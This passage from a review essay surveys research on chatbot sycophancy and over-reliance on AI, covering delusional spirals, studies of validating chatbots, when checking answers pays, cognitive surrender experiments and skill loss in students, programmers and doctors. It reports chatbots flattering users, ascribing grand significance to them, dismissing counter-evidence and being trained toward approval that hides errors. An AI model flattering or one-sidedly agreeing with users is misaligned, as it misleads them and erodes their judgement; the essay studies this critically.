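The simulation's rates can't be taken as estimates for real users, because they depend on settings the researchers chose for convenience. A starting belief of 50 per cent might suit someone with doubts about a vaccine, but few people think there is a 50 per cent chance that they live in a false universe. Chandra and colleagues report that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers all the rates but doesn't change the pattern. The simulated user also hears only from the chatbot for 100 rounds, while a real user can get bored, search the web or ask a relative.

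Chandra and colleagues aren't quite right to argue that an ideal reasoner shows the most resistance to delusion we could expect from a human. A stubborn person who ignores what a chatbot tells her will learn less than the ideal reasoner but will also be harder to delude. Other people may be easier to delude than the ideal reasoner. Dohnány et al. propose that chatbots' habits and human biases amplify each other, particularly in vulnerable users who are becoming isolated.

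Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 spirals. These cases show that spirals happen, but we can't use them to estimate how often, because nobody knows how many went unrecorded and an enormous number of people use chatbots without trouble. Sharma and colleagues' study is a better guide to frequency because it counted severe cases in ordinary Claude conversations, and it found that they were rare.

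*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) supports the proposed mechanism. In these logs, 37.5 per cent of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user, for instance by telling one user that an idea could become "multibillion-dollar IP". The chatbots also sometimes dismissed counter-evidence. The logs can't show that the praise caused the delusions, because users who announce a great discovery also invite more praise.

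### Which chatbot made people think?

In an experiment by Hall and Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026, each of 438 participants picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their view, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its default behaviour. Lee (2026) describes the experiment in a Korean article, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees").

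People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who used the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and developed their thoughts in more depth, which Hall and Hart take as a sign of mental effort. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

The result for the default chatbot matters most because it suggests that ordinary users already get the kind of flattering responses tested in Cheng and colleagues' comparison. The evidence that disagreement improves thinking is weaker. People write more when someone contradicts them, but some of that may be an effort to win the argument, and people can feel they have learned something when they haven't. Still, someone who has to explain why she won't ring her boyfriend first at least has a chance to notice that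 her reason is poor.

Lee says that Hall and Hart lean more towards the view that people's wish for validation makes AI agreeable than the view that AI makes people lazy. Both views could be true.

### Do users see through flattery?

Many users notice when a chatbot flatters them. If all users noticed flattery and discounted it, sycophancy would be little more than an annoyance. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's ChatGPT forum. Users there spotted stock phrases of praise, fed the chatbot bad business ideas to see whether it would object, compared its answers with those of other models and asked the same question in different ways. Some told it to challenge them or learned to phrase questions neutrally, while others skipped over the compliments.

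The researchers found these discussions by searching for words related to sycophancy, so their sample doesn't show what share of users notice it. Some of the users they quote noticed too late. One had believed, because of ChatGPT's praise, that a project would succeed, and lost all motivation on realising that the praise meant nothing. Torres also came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, but his spiral continued.

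People may also notice the wrong part of sycophancy. To build a questionnaire for measuring it, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, had 877 people read other users' conversations with chatbots and rate the chatbots' behaviour. The ratings fell into three groups. In their second and third samples, they correlated these with how much readers trusted the chatbot and would want to use it. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

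| Behaviour | Typical item | Correlation with trust | Correlation with wanting to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Supported the user's viewpoint | −0.01 and 0.02 | 0.01 and 0.07 |
| Obsequiousness | Showed excessive flattery | −0.26 and −0.34 | −0.18 and −0.23 |
| Excitement | Was enthusiastic about the conversation | 0.24 and 0.25 | 0.29 and 0.32 |

People who read chatbot conversations in which they had no stake trusted the chatbot less if it fawned, but not if it merely agreed with everything. The users themselves may be less alert. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants received replies about their own behaviour or a situation they imagined as their own, and they trusted the affirming chatbot more than the critical one. Stanford University (2026) reports that they rated the two as equally objective. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says that users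 know models flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and more morally dogmatic.

Users discount gushing compliments but not quiet, one-sided agreement, which misleads them more. If a developer removed the compliments and left the agreement, users would complain less, but they could find the chatbot more persuasive without the compliments to make them wary.

### When validation helps

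Noshin and colleagues found positive feeling about sycophancy in roughly 10 per cent of the discussions and serious concern in about the same share, although they estimated both from word lists. People dealing with trauma, isolation or harsh self-criticism described validation as support they couldn't get elsewhere. Some said it had helped them recognise abuse, and a few credited it with saving their lives. One commenter compared it to the "unconditional positive regard" that the psychotherapist Carl Rogers considered essential to therapy.

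Nobody checked these accounts or followed up with the people, but they are plausible. Someone whose partner has taught her to doubt her own judgement may be less certain than the evidence warrants, and agreement would then move her closer to the truth. In Cheng and colleagues' general advice questions, humans also endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time. But going along with the user can do harm in other cases. A user with health anxiety complained on the Reddit forum that ChatGPT gave illness statistics whenever asked, which fed the anxiety.

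Validation seems safest when it concerns how a person feels, and riskiest when it endorses a claim that neither the person nor the chatbot has checked, especially one about somebody who isn't there to answer. A chatbot can acknowledge feelings without endorsing such claims. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes two experiments in which 1,035 US adults discussed their most deeply held political views with a chatbot that challenged them. One version was blunt, another acknowledged the participant's view and hedged its own, and a third did the same but also paraphrased what people said and asked them questions. People who talked to the third version became less extreme in their views, less hostile to opponents and more willing to accept that they might be wrong. An assistant built this way could tell the café owner that a short till is a miserable worry, and then ask her who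 was working on the other nights when money went missing.

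## Why people stop checking answers

People stop questioning a chatbot partly because it flatters them, but also because checking takes time. When most answers are right, most checks find no errors. Skipping the check can therefore be good judgement with a reliable system but a serious mistake with an unreliable one.

### When checking pays

Checking an answer is worth the effort when:

Error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error > cost of checking

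Suppose the café owner asks her assistant about suppliers, tax and food safety. Acting on a wrong answer costs her $100 on average, checking an answer takes $4 worth of her time, and checking catches 80 per cent of errors. If the assistant is right 90 per cent of the time, a check saves her 0.10 × 0.8 × $100 = $8 on average, which is more than the $4 it costs. Checking stops being worthwhile once the assistant is right more than 95 per cent of the time. At 97 per cent, for example, a check saves her only $2.40 on average.

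| Assistant | What she does | Uncaught errors per 1,000 answers | Total cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | Checks everything | 20 | $6 |
| Right 97% of the time | Checks nothing | 30 | $3 |
| Right 90% of the time but seems 97% reliable | Checks nothing | 100 | $10 |

If she switches to the better assistant and stops checking, more errors get past her, but her total cost halves. A rise in uncaught errors therefore doesn't prove that she has become careless. But if a 90 per cent reliable assistant seems 97 per cent reliable, she wrongly stops checking and all 100 errors get through.

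She can do better by checking selectively. Suppose the assistant that is right 97 per cent of the time makes 30 errors in 1,000 answers, 20 of them on 200 questions about tax. If she checks only the tax answers, her cost falls to $2.20 per answer, against $3 for checking nothing and $4.60 for checking everything. People do seem to check selectively, as Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should I Trust This?* through interviews and a survey. In their experiment with 5,151 people, participants were sceptical of medical answers whatever confidence label or source came with them.

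But people can also skip checks that would be worth making, in some cases because the cost of an error may fall on someone else. If the café owner's customers bear $60 of every $100 lost to an error, checking the assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time saves her only $3.20, so she has no selfish reason to do it.

Checking also requires knowledge. If she can catch only 30 per cent of errors about tax, a check saves her $3 but costs $4, so it isn't worthwhile, even though tax is where she most needs help. Long use of AI may lower that percentage further. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, describes one who delegated most fully to AI on the parts of a project they knew least about. The AI changed so many things at once that the student found it harder to tell whether it was on the right track, and the software never worked as intended.

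A mistaken belief in an assistant's reliability can also last a long time, because someone who doesn't check finds few errors. Checking 100 randomly chosen answers would cost the café owner $400. She would expect to find two or three errors but would find about eight. She would then have reason to start checking again, which would save her $4 on every later answer.

### Fluency as a sign of truth

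An assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time could seem right 97 per cent of the time because it writes well. People tend to find a statement more believable when it is easy to take in, and when another person answers fluently, it is often a fair sign that they know the subject.

Suppose a colleague is right 90 per cent of the time. She answers without hesitating 90 per cent of the time when she is right, but only 25 per cent of the time when she is wrong. Out of 1,000 answers, 810 are unhesitating and right, and 25 are unhesitating and wrong, so her unhesitating answers are right 97 per cent of the time. A chatbot with the same overall accuracy that never hesitates is right only 90 per cent of the time, however fluent it sounds. A user who trusts its fluent answers as much as the colleague's unhesitating ones will overrate them, and may stop checking them as a result.

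In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on whether people notice AI errors, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point out that true and false answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent. They also report that adding an explanation can make people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas citing sources tends to reduce reliance on wrong ones. They suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. Signs of confidence can also discourage checking. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees took a high-confidence label to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

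*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) compares the effect of fluent dialogue to seeing faces in clouds. Coherent, responsive language gives people the impression of a mind that understands, and they may then treat the chatbot as they would a trusted expert. This is a plausible theory of how people interpret chatbots, but it isn't a measurement of how often they check the answers.

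There is little direct evidence on whether fluent wording makes people check answers less. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that a conversation with an AI persuaded people much more than a bare statement of the answer the AI favoured. A conversation contains arguments as well as smooth wording, so we can't tell which of them persuaded people. A better test would give people the same answer and reasons in either polished or clumsy prose, and count how many looked them up.

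### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when available evidence shows it is wrong. Psychologists were studying it by the 1990s. It can lead people to follow bad advice, as when the café owner accepts a forecast that she has enough milk although she can see that the fridge is half empty. It can also lead them to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm.

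*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites earlier research in which people scrutinised automated aids less as they came to trust them. Holding people accountable for accuracy reduced this effect, which suggests that the drop in scrutiny isn't simply due to a limit on what people can notice.

Novices tend to rely on AI advice too much and experts too little, according to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026). In its experiment on personal finance, people who considered themselves experts accepted less of the advice as they went on, even though it was always appropriate. The researchers attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing the advice against one's own judgement. People who tire of evaluating advice may therefore start to reject it rather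 than accept it, and lose the benefit of good advice.

### Shaw and Nave's experiments on cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) distinguishes two ways of handing work to an AI. Cognitive offloading means giving a tool a defined subtask while still directing the reasoning. The café owner does this when she has an assistant add up her invoices and then compares the total with her bank statement. Cognitive surrender means adopting an AI answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny, as she would if she asked whether she could afford a second barista and hired one because the assistant said yes. Unlike automation bias, surrender can happen when no contrary evidence is in view.

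They tested for surrender in three experiments and a small online replication, with 1,372 people in total. Participants answered seven questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

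Participants with AI access could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) in a window beside the question. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short, confident rationale. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, including those from participants who had access but didn't use it.

| Experiment | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
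| First (359 people) | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third (450 people), without rewards or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third, with rewards and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

In the first experiment, people with access to the AI consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. Access also raised average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 per cent, and confidence didn't fall significantly among those who happened to receive more wrong answers.

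The 80 per cent figure makes people look more gullible than they were, because the AI's wrong answers were ones that people often reach by themselves. Of every 100 people who consulted the AI and were given a wrong answer, at most 20 answered correctly. About 46 would have done so without the AI, assuming they would have matched the group that didn't have it. So the AI turned about a quarter of them from right to wrong, while most of the others who followed it would have been wrong anyway. Shaw and Nave count every case of following a wrong answer as surrender, and by that measure people surrendered in 73 per cent of the cases where they consulted the AI and it was wrong. That count must include some people who worked through the problem, made the usual mistake and then saw that the AI's answer matched theirs.

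Some of this surrender may also have been sensible. Participants in the first experiment earned nothing extra for a correct answer, so an error had little consequence for them, and they had no reason to expect ChatGPT to be wrong half the time. Shaw and Nave say that surrender can be the best choice when the system is more reliable than the person.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. On questions without AI, this lowered accuracy from 47 to 33 per cent. Among people who consulted the AI at least twice, the time limit lowered accuracy from 80 to 71 per cent when the AI was right and from 20 to 12 per cent when it was wrong. Hurried people with a correct AI did much better than unhurried people without one (71 against 47 per cent). That is a good reason to use such a tool, but it may also lead people in a hurry to depend on it.

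In the third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent among the rest. The rewards and feedback made people think harder, and they were also more accurate when they had no AI. But the harm from wrong AI answers didn't shrink. Those answers lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points with rewards and feedback, compared with 12 points without them.

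That comparison is rough because the figures without AI come from a single question per person. Shaw and Nave also didn't test rewards and feedback separately, so we don't know whether people responded to the money or to learning that the AI had misled them.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who can't check an answer can still say "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 people to study whether AI advice makes people less willing to say so. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants always had the option of saying they didn't know. The researchers chose these questions because the AI, a model called Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time.

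In the later experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the percentage of questions that people declined to answer.

| Experiment | People | No money: without AI | No money: with AI | Money: without AI | Money: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | 314 | 36 | 6 | – | – |
| 1b: recorded AI answers on request | 310 | 44 | 3 | – | – |
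| 2: also asked for confidence | 812 | 17 | 1 | 21 | 2 |
| 3: reminder of the payments at every question | 843 | 32 | 2 | 41 | 8 |
| 4: AI answers appeared automatically | 853 | 35 | 1 | 39 | 7 |

Without money at stake, people with AI gave more answers but got only 9 per cent of the questions right, compared with 27.5 per cent for people without it. So as well as filling gaps in people's knowledge, the AI led some of them to get questions wrong that they would have got right on their own.

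The payments made people somewhat more careful. In the third experiment, they asked for AI advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they got more questions right. They could have avoided any loss by answering "I don't know" to all six, but based on the experiment's averages, people with AI still lost about 6 cents per question, while those without it lost about half a cent.

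Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, following it can't count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. Following it did lead to poor results, but the decision to follow it may still have been sensible, because participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. Someone who hears from a usually reliable source that the uniform is red has a reason to write "red". If the AI were usually right, a drop in "I don't know" answers would mostly be an improvement, but the researchers haven't yet tested that case.

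People's confidence is harder to justify. In the second experiment, when no money was at stake, those with AI rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 but got only one question in ten right. Those without AI rated theirs at 30 and got 28 per cent right, so their confidence roughly matched their performance.

In the fourth experiment, people who were shown an AI answer automatically were about as unwilling to admit ignorance as people who had chosen to ask for one. This experiment is the most relevant to everyday products, because search engines and writing tools increasingly show AI answers that users didn't request.

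### Do people learn from an AI's mistakes?

If people notice that an assistant keeps getting things wrong, they should start to check it or ignore it. Jones and colleagues tested this with questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic. After answering 30 of them, each participant discussed five with an AI and could then change their answers. The AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

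When participants saw the correct answer after each discussion, the always-right AI persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the always-wrong one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the always-right AI persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the always-wrong one 48 per cent, which was not a reliable difference. Participants generally trusted the AI at first and lost trust only when they had evidence against it.

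The questions were so hard that a separate group of students answered only 47 per cent of them correctly, slightly worse than guessing between the two options, so participants had little knowledge to judge the AI's arguments by. People might spot a bad adviser without help in areas they know well. But they often ask an AI about things they don't, and they may find out late, or never, whether the answer was right. The café owner will soon find out if a supplier's phone number is wrong, but she may never learn that a different price would have sold more cakes.

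### How often do people check?

The answer depends on what counts as checking. Blanchard and colleagues separate being sceptical of an answer, verifying it and relying on it, and find that most studies measure only reliance. Shaw and Nave's experiments, for example, show how often people followed wrong answers but not how many tried to check them first. Studies that do look at checking give very different figures:

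| Source | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | What 1,000 US AI users said they do | Most verify at least some of the time |
| *The Decision to Verify* (2026) | Whether participants consulted the chatbot, its links or other web pages during a set of questions | Only 13% consulted nothing at all |
| *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) | Use of the references in chatbots' answers | Below 25% on every platform; for ChatGPT, about 22% hovered over and 12% clicked |
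| Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* | Whether users questioned or disputed an answer in their next message | 28.7% of 368,644 replies |

These results are compatible. Someone who looks up only 5 per cent of the answers she gets can truthfully say that she sometimes verifies them, and she would count among the 87 per cent who consulted something.

Biswas and Lin's figure comes from real conversations, but it could be too high or too low. It counts users who ask "Are you sure?", although that question goes back to the system that gave the answer. It misses anyone who checked the answer in another browser tab without mentioning it. About two-thirds of the replies come from conversations that users chose to share publicly, and these may not be typical.

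Users often have little to check in any case. In the same records, 31.9 per cent of answers appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33 per cent contained a web address. Some platforms may have shown links that the records don't preserve, but the gap is very large.

None of these rates shows by itself that people check too little. Clicking on 12 per cent of references could be plenty for recipes and far too few for tax law. Blanchard and colleagues also note that researchers haven't yet established whether the AI advisers that organisations offer reduce scrutiny compared with conventional search. A survey of 319 knowledge workers, summarised in *PAUSE* (Ul Alam, 2026), found that those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. However, they may be more confident because they use AI for tasks it does well.

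### Fluency or engagement?

Most of these findings would probably hold for any fluent assistant. Shaw and Nave, like Marcoccia and colleagues, varied whether people had an AI or whether it was right, but not whether its developer had trained it for approval. Shaw and Nave's participants used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has trained partly on users' reactions, but the experiments didn't compare it with another model. People would still have good and bad reasons not to check answers if every company stopped using engagement and approval signals.

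Only a few results address what approval adds. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people trusted the affirming chatbot more than the critical one. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the persuasive strategy most strongly associated with success among those they examined, although they didn't randomly assign its use. Both results suggest that training for approval could make an assistant seem more reliable without making it more accurate.

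Training for approval might also reduce checking by correcting only the errors that users notice. Suppose an assistant makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers and the café owner notices half of them without checking. She rates those answers poorly, and training removes 40 of the errors she can see. The assistant's accuracy has risen from 90 to 94 per cent, but the owner now notices only 10 errors and concludes that it is 99 per cent reliable. At 94 per cent accuracy, a check would still save her an average of $4.80 for $4 of effort, but she thinks it would save only 80 cents, so she stops checking. Sixty errors then get through, when checking would have cut them to 12. She is still better off than if she had used the old assistant without checking, but she can't see 50 of the 60 remaining errors and will give those answers a thumbs-up.

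## How skill, persistence and curiosity change with use

Checking an AI's answers takes skill, and long use of an AI might leave people less able and less inclined to check them. They might do a task worse once the AI is gone, give up on it sooner, or ask fewer questions in general. Randomised experiments provide evidence that people perform worse, and weaker evidence that they give up sooner, at least in the minutes after they lose the AI. The same experiments provide much less evidence about curiosity.

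People who do worse without AI may have lost a skill, as an experienced doctor might, or never acquired it, as might happen to a student who lets an AI do her exercises. Most of the experiments test learners, so they are better evidence about failing to acquire skills than about losing them.

### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. Participants solved fraction problems, such as (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, or answered exam-style questions about short texts. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, the researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could just type "answer?" and copy the result.

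The researchers then removed the AI, and everyone did the same three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they got right.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, control group | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with an unaided pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
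| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with AI could reach three by copying its answers. They dropped 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with AI, so more weak solvers stayed in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone without AI at the start. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

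A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so giving up lowers the solve rate by itself. People who had used AI gave up more often, but they also made more mistakes on the problems they attempted. In the second experiment they got roughly 79 per cent of those problems right, against 83 per cent in the control group. In the reading experiment the figures were about 83 and 90 per cent.

It's less clear that skipping shows a loss of persistence. Participants weren't penalised for skipping, and someone who has just lost a convenient tool may be too annoyed to try three more fraction problems. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder than before, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. They didn't test either explanation. They tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the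 effect may have disappeared by the next day, or may build up with daily use.

In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65 per cent of the problems, whereas those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group's 77 per cent. But people chose how to use the AI, so the difference may not mean that answers do more harm than hints. The 37 people who said they hadn't used the AI at all solved 89 per cent, although they, like the control group, had no help from it. They were probably more able or more motivated in ways that three easy pretest questions didn't detect, and the same could be true of the people who asked for hints.

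In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people who requested AI help did worse once it was gone. This may be because people who find puzzles hard are likely to request more help. The experiment also found that people used the AI more when access cost less. This result is easier to interpret, and it suggests that free, instant help will tempt people to practise less.

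### Practice and exams

Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning the kind of help people get. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this with nearly a thousand high school students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in about fifty classrooms at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions. In each session, the students practised maths problems with their notes and textbook, then took an exam without help.

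In one study, students who practised with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4 scored 48 per cent higher in practice than students without AI, but 17 per cent lower in the exam. A second group used a tutoring version with instructions to protect learning, which the researchers wrote with input from teachers. This version raised practice scores by 127 per cent and largely removed the harm in the exam.

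The tutoring version is encouraging because it avoided harm, but that is a modest result for a tool that more than doubled practice scores. Those scores mostly showed what students could do while using the tool. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a working-paper version of the study, reports that each exam followed the practice in the same session, so the results don't show what students remembered weeks later.

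Other AI help has improved learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to receive maths hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, although the two kinds of hint didn't differ significantly. The harm in the Turkish trial therefore seems to come from students using the chatbot as what the researchers call a "crutch", and not from any contact with AI.

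Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that students who used AI were too optimistic about their learning. If students can't tell that a tool has taught them little, their ratings won't show the developer that. Training a chatbot on those ratings would then do little to make it offer hints instead of answers, even if hints taught more. Bastani and colleagues' trial didn't test such training.

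### Ten years of maths homework

Experiments measure learning in small groups, while companies' usage records cover millions of people but mostly show what those people produce with AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes this gap and says that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform, to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to read and manipulate a graph on the screen. If students were using chatbots, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to the graph problems after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

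Over eleven quarters, the time students spent on word problems fell by 27 per cent among college students, 31 per cent among high school students and 9 per cent among middle school students. It showed no change among fifth-graders. A separate set of placement tests helps to rule out that students had simply become quicker at word problems, because response times on those problems fell when students took the tests unsupervised but not when they were supervised.

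The researchers then looked at whether students still knew the material. On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. This would lower a student's chance of answering correctly from 60 per cent to about 53 per cent. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 per cent, which would raise the same student's chance from 60 per cent to about 74 per cent. A teacher who saw only the unsupervised results would think students were improving.

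There is strong evidence that students study differently, but weaker evidence that they have lost knowledge. The evidence for lost knowledge comes from 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2 to 44 per cent. The researchers never observed AI use directly. Their data on study times and test results also come from different students, so they can't show that those who hurried through their homework were the ones who failed. FutureEd notes that the paper, released in June 2026, has not yet been peer reviewed. Four of its five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS and may benefit from worries about chatbots, although the finding also implies that the company's estimates of what students know have become less reliable.

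### Programmers learning a new library

Workers also learn on the job, often while someone is waiting for the result. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

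The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz and weren't significantly faster on average. All of them finished the second task, but four people without AI ran out of time. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code), probably because those without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and learned from fixing them.

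Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Let it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
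| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

These groups are very small, and people chose how to use the AI. Those who kept asking it to fix their code may have done so because they were already struggling.

Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Participants without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so experience didn't fully protect people learning something new. The study covers only one session, with an immediate quiz. A working programmer would use the library again and might catch up within a week.

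Unlike the Turkish students, the programmers who used AI seemed to have some idea of what they had missed, since they reported learning less than those without it. Both groups said they enjoyed the task, so an AI developer who asked only about enjoyment would have seen little sign of a problem.

### Doctors who already had the skill

Endoscopists look for growths in the bowel with a camera, and some now use AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. This software isn't a chatbot and doesn't give flattering responses, but it lets researchers study people who had the skill before they started using AI.

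*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of lost skill. In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres had done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of the procedures done in the three months before the centres introduced AI software, and in 22.4 per cent of those done in the three months after. If that drop reflects lost skill, patients could be harmed whenever the software is unavailable. But the researchers didn't assign anyone at random, and differences in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop.

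A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
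|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the software, but after adjusting for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. The trial could still have missed an effect. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and because the order of the phases was fixed, other changes over the years could have hidden an effect. The estimate for experienced doctors is still consistent with a drop from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one.

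*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even reports better results among doctors who had trained with the software, but it was a retrospective study of only six people. These studies give hospitals a reason to monitor doctors' unaided detection rates, but they don't establish that the software makes experienced doctors worse.

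### Do people become less curious?

We can't infer a loss of curiosity from skipped problems or shorter homework. Someone can give up on fractions and then spend the evening asking a chatbot about black holes. Chatbots also make questions easier to ask, so people might well ask more.

Shen and Tamkin's recordings are more relevant because they show what people asked. Recordings were available for 25 of the programmers who had AI, and 21 of them asked for at least one explanation. Requests for explanations outnumbered requests for code by 79 to 51. Most of these programmers still wanted to understand the work even though the AI could do all of it. Four people began with questions and then handed over the coding, which looks more like a loss of curiosity, but they had been told to finish as fast as they could.

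*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI also weakens scepticism, because people who automate more of their work have fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider other points of view and doubt what they read. This is plausible, but it's an inference from other research. Someone with fewer occasions to be sceptical might still be as sceptical as ever when one arises.

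Some of the evidence comes from surveys. Shen and Tamkin mention surveys in which frequent AI users showed weaker critical thinking or knowledge workers reported putting in less mental effort. Surveys can show how people experience their work and which habits go together, but not whether AI made people less critical or less critical people use more AI. A single survey also can't show change over time, and people may misreport what they do. Rismanchian and colleagues cite a study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those who showed clear signs of AI use denied it.

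Other evidence comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. Mitchell and colleagues cite initial findings that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity (signals from different parts of the brain vary together less). This may mean that writing with AI takes less mental work, or a different kind, while they do it. We'd expect something similar from someone using a calculator instead of doing long division. An EEG recorded during a task can't show that someone has become less curious outside it, and small samples make even the immediate difference uncertain.

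A direct test would randomly assign people to different assistants or to no AI for several months. At the start, at the end and again after a break, researchers could count how often participants looked up something they didn't need for the task and how often they challenged a wrong answer. The group without AI would be needed because people's curiosity may change for other reasons.

### The irony of automation

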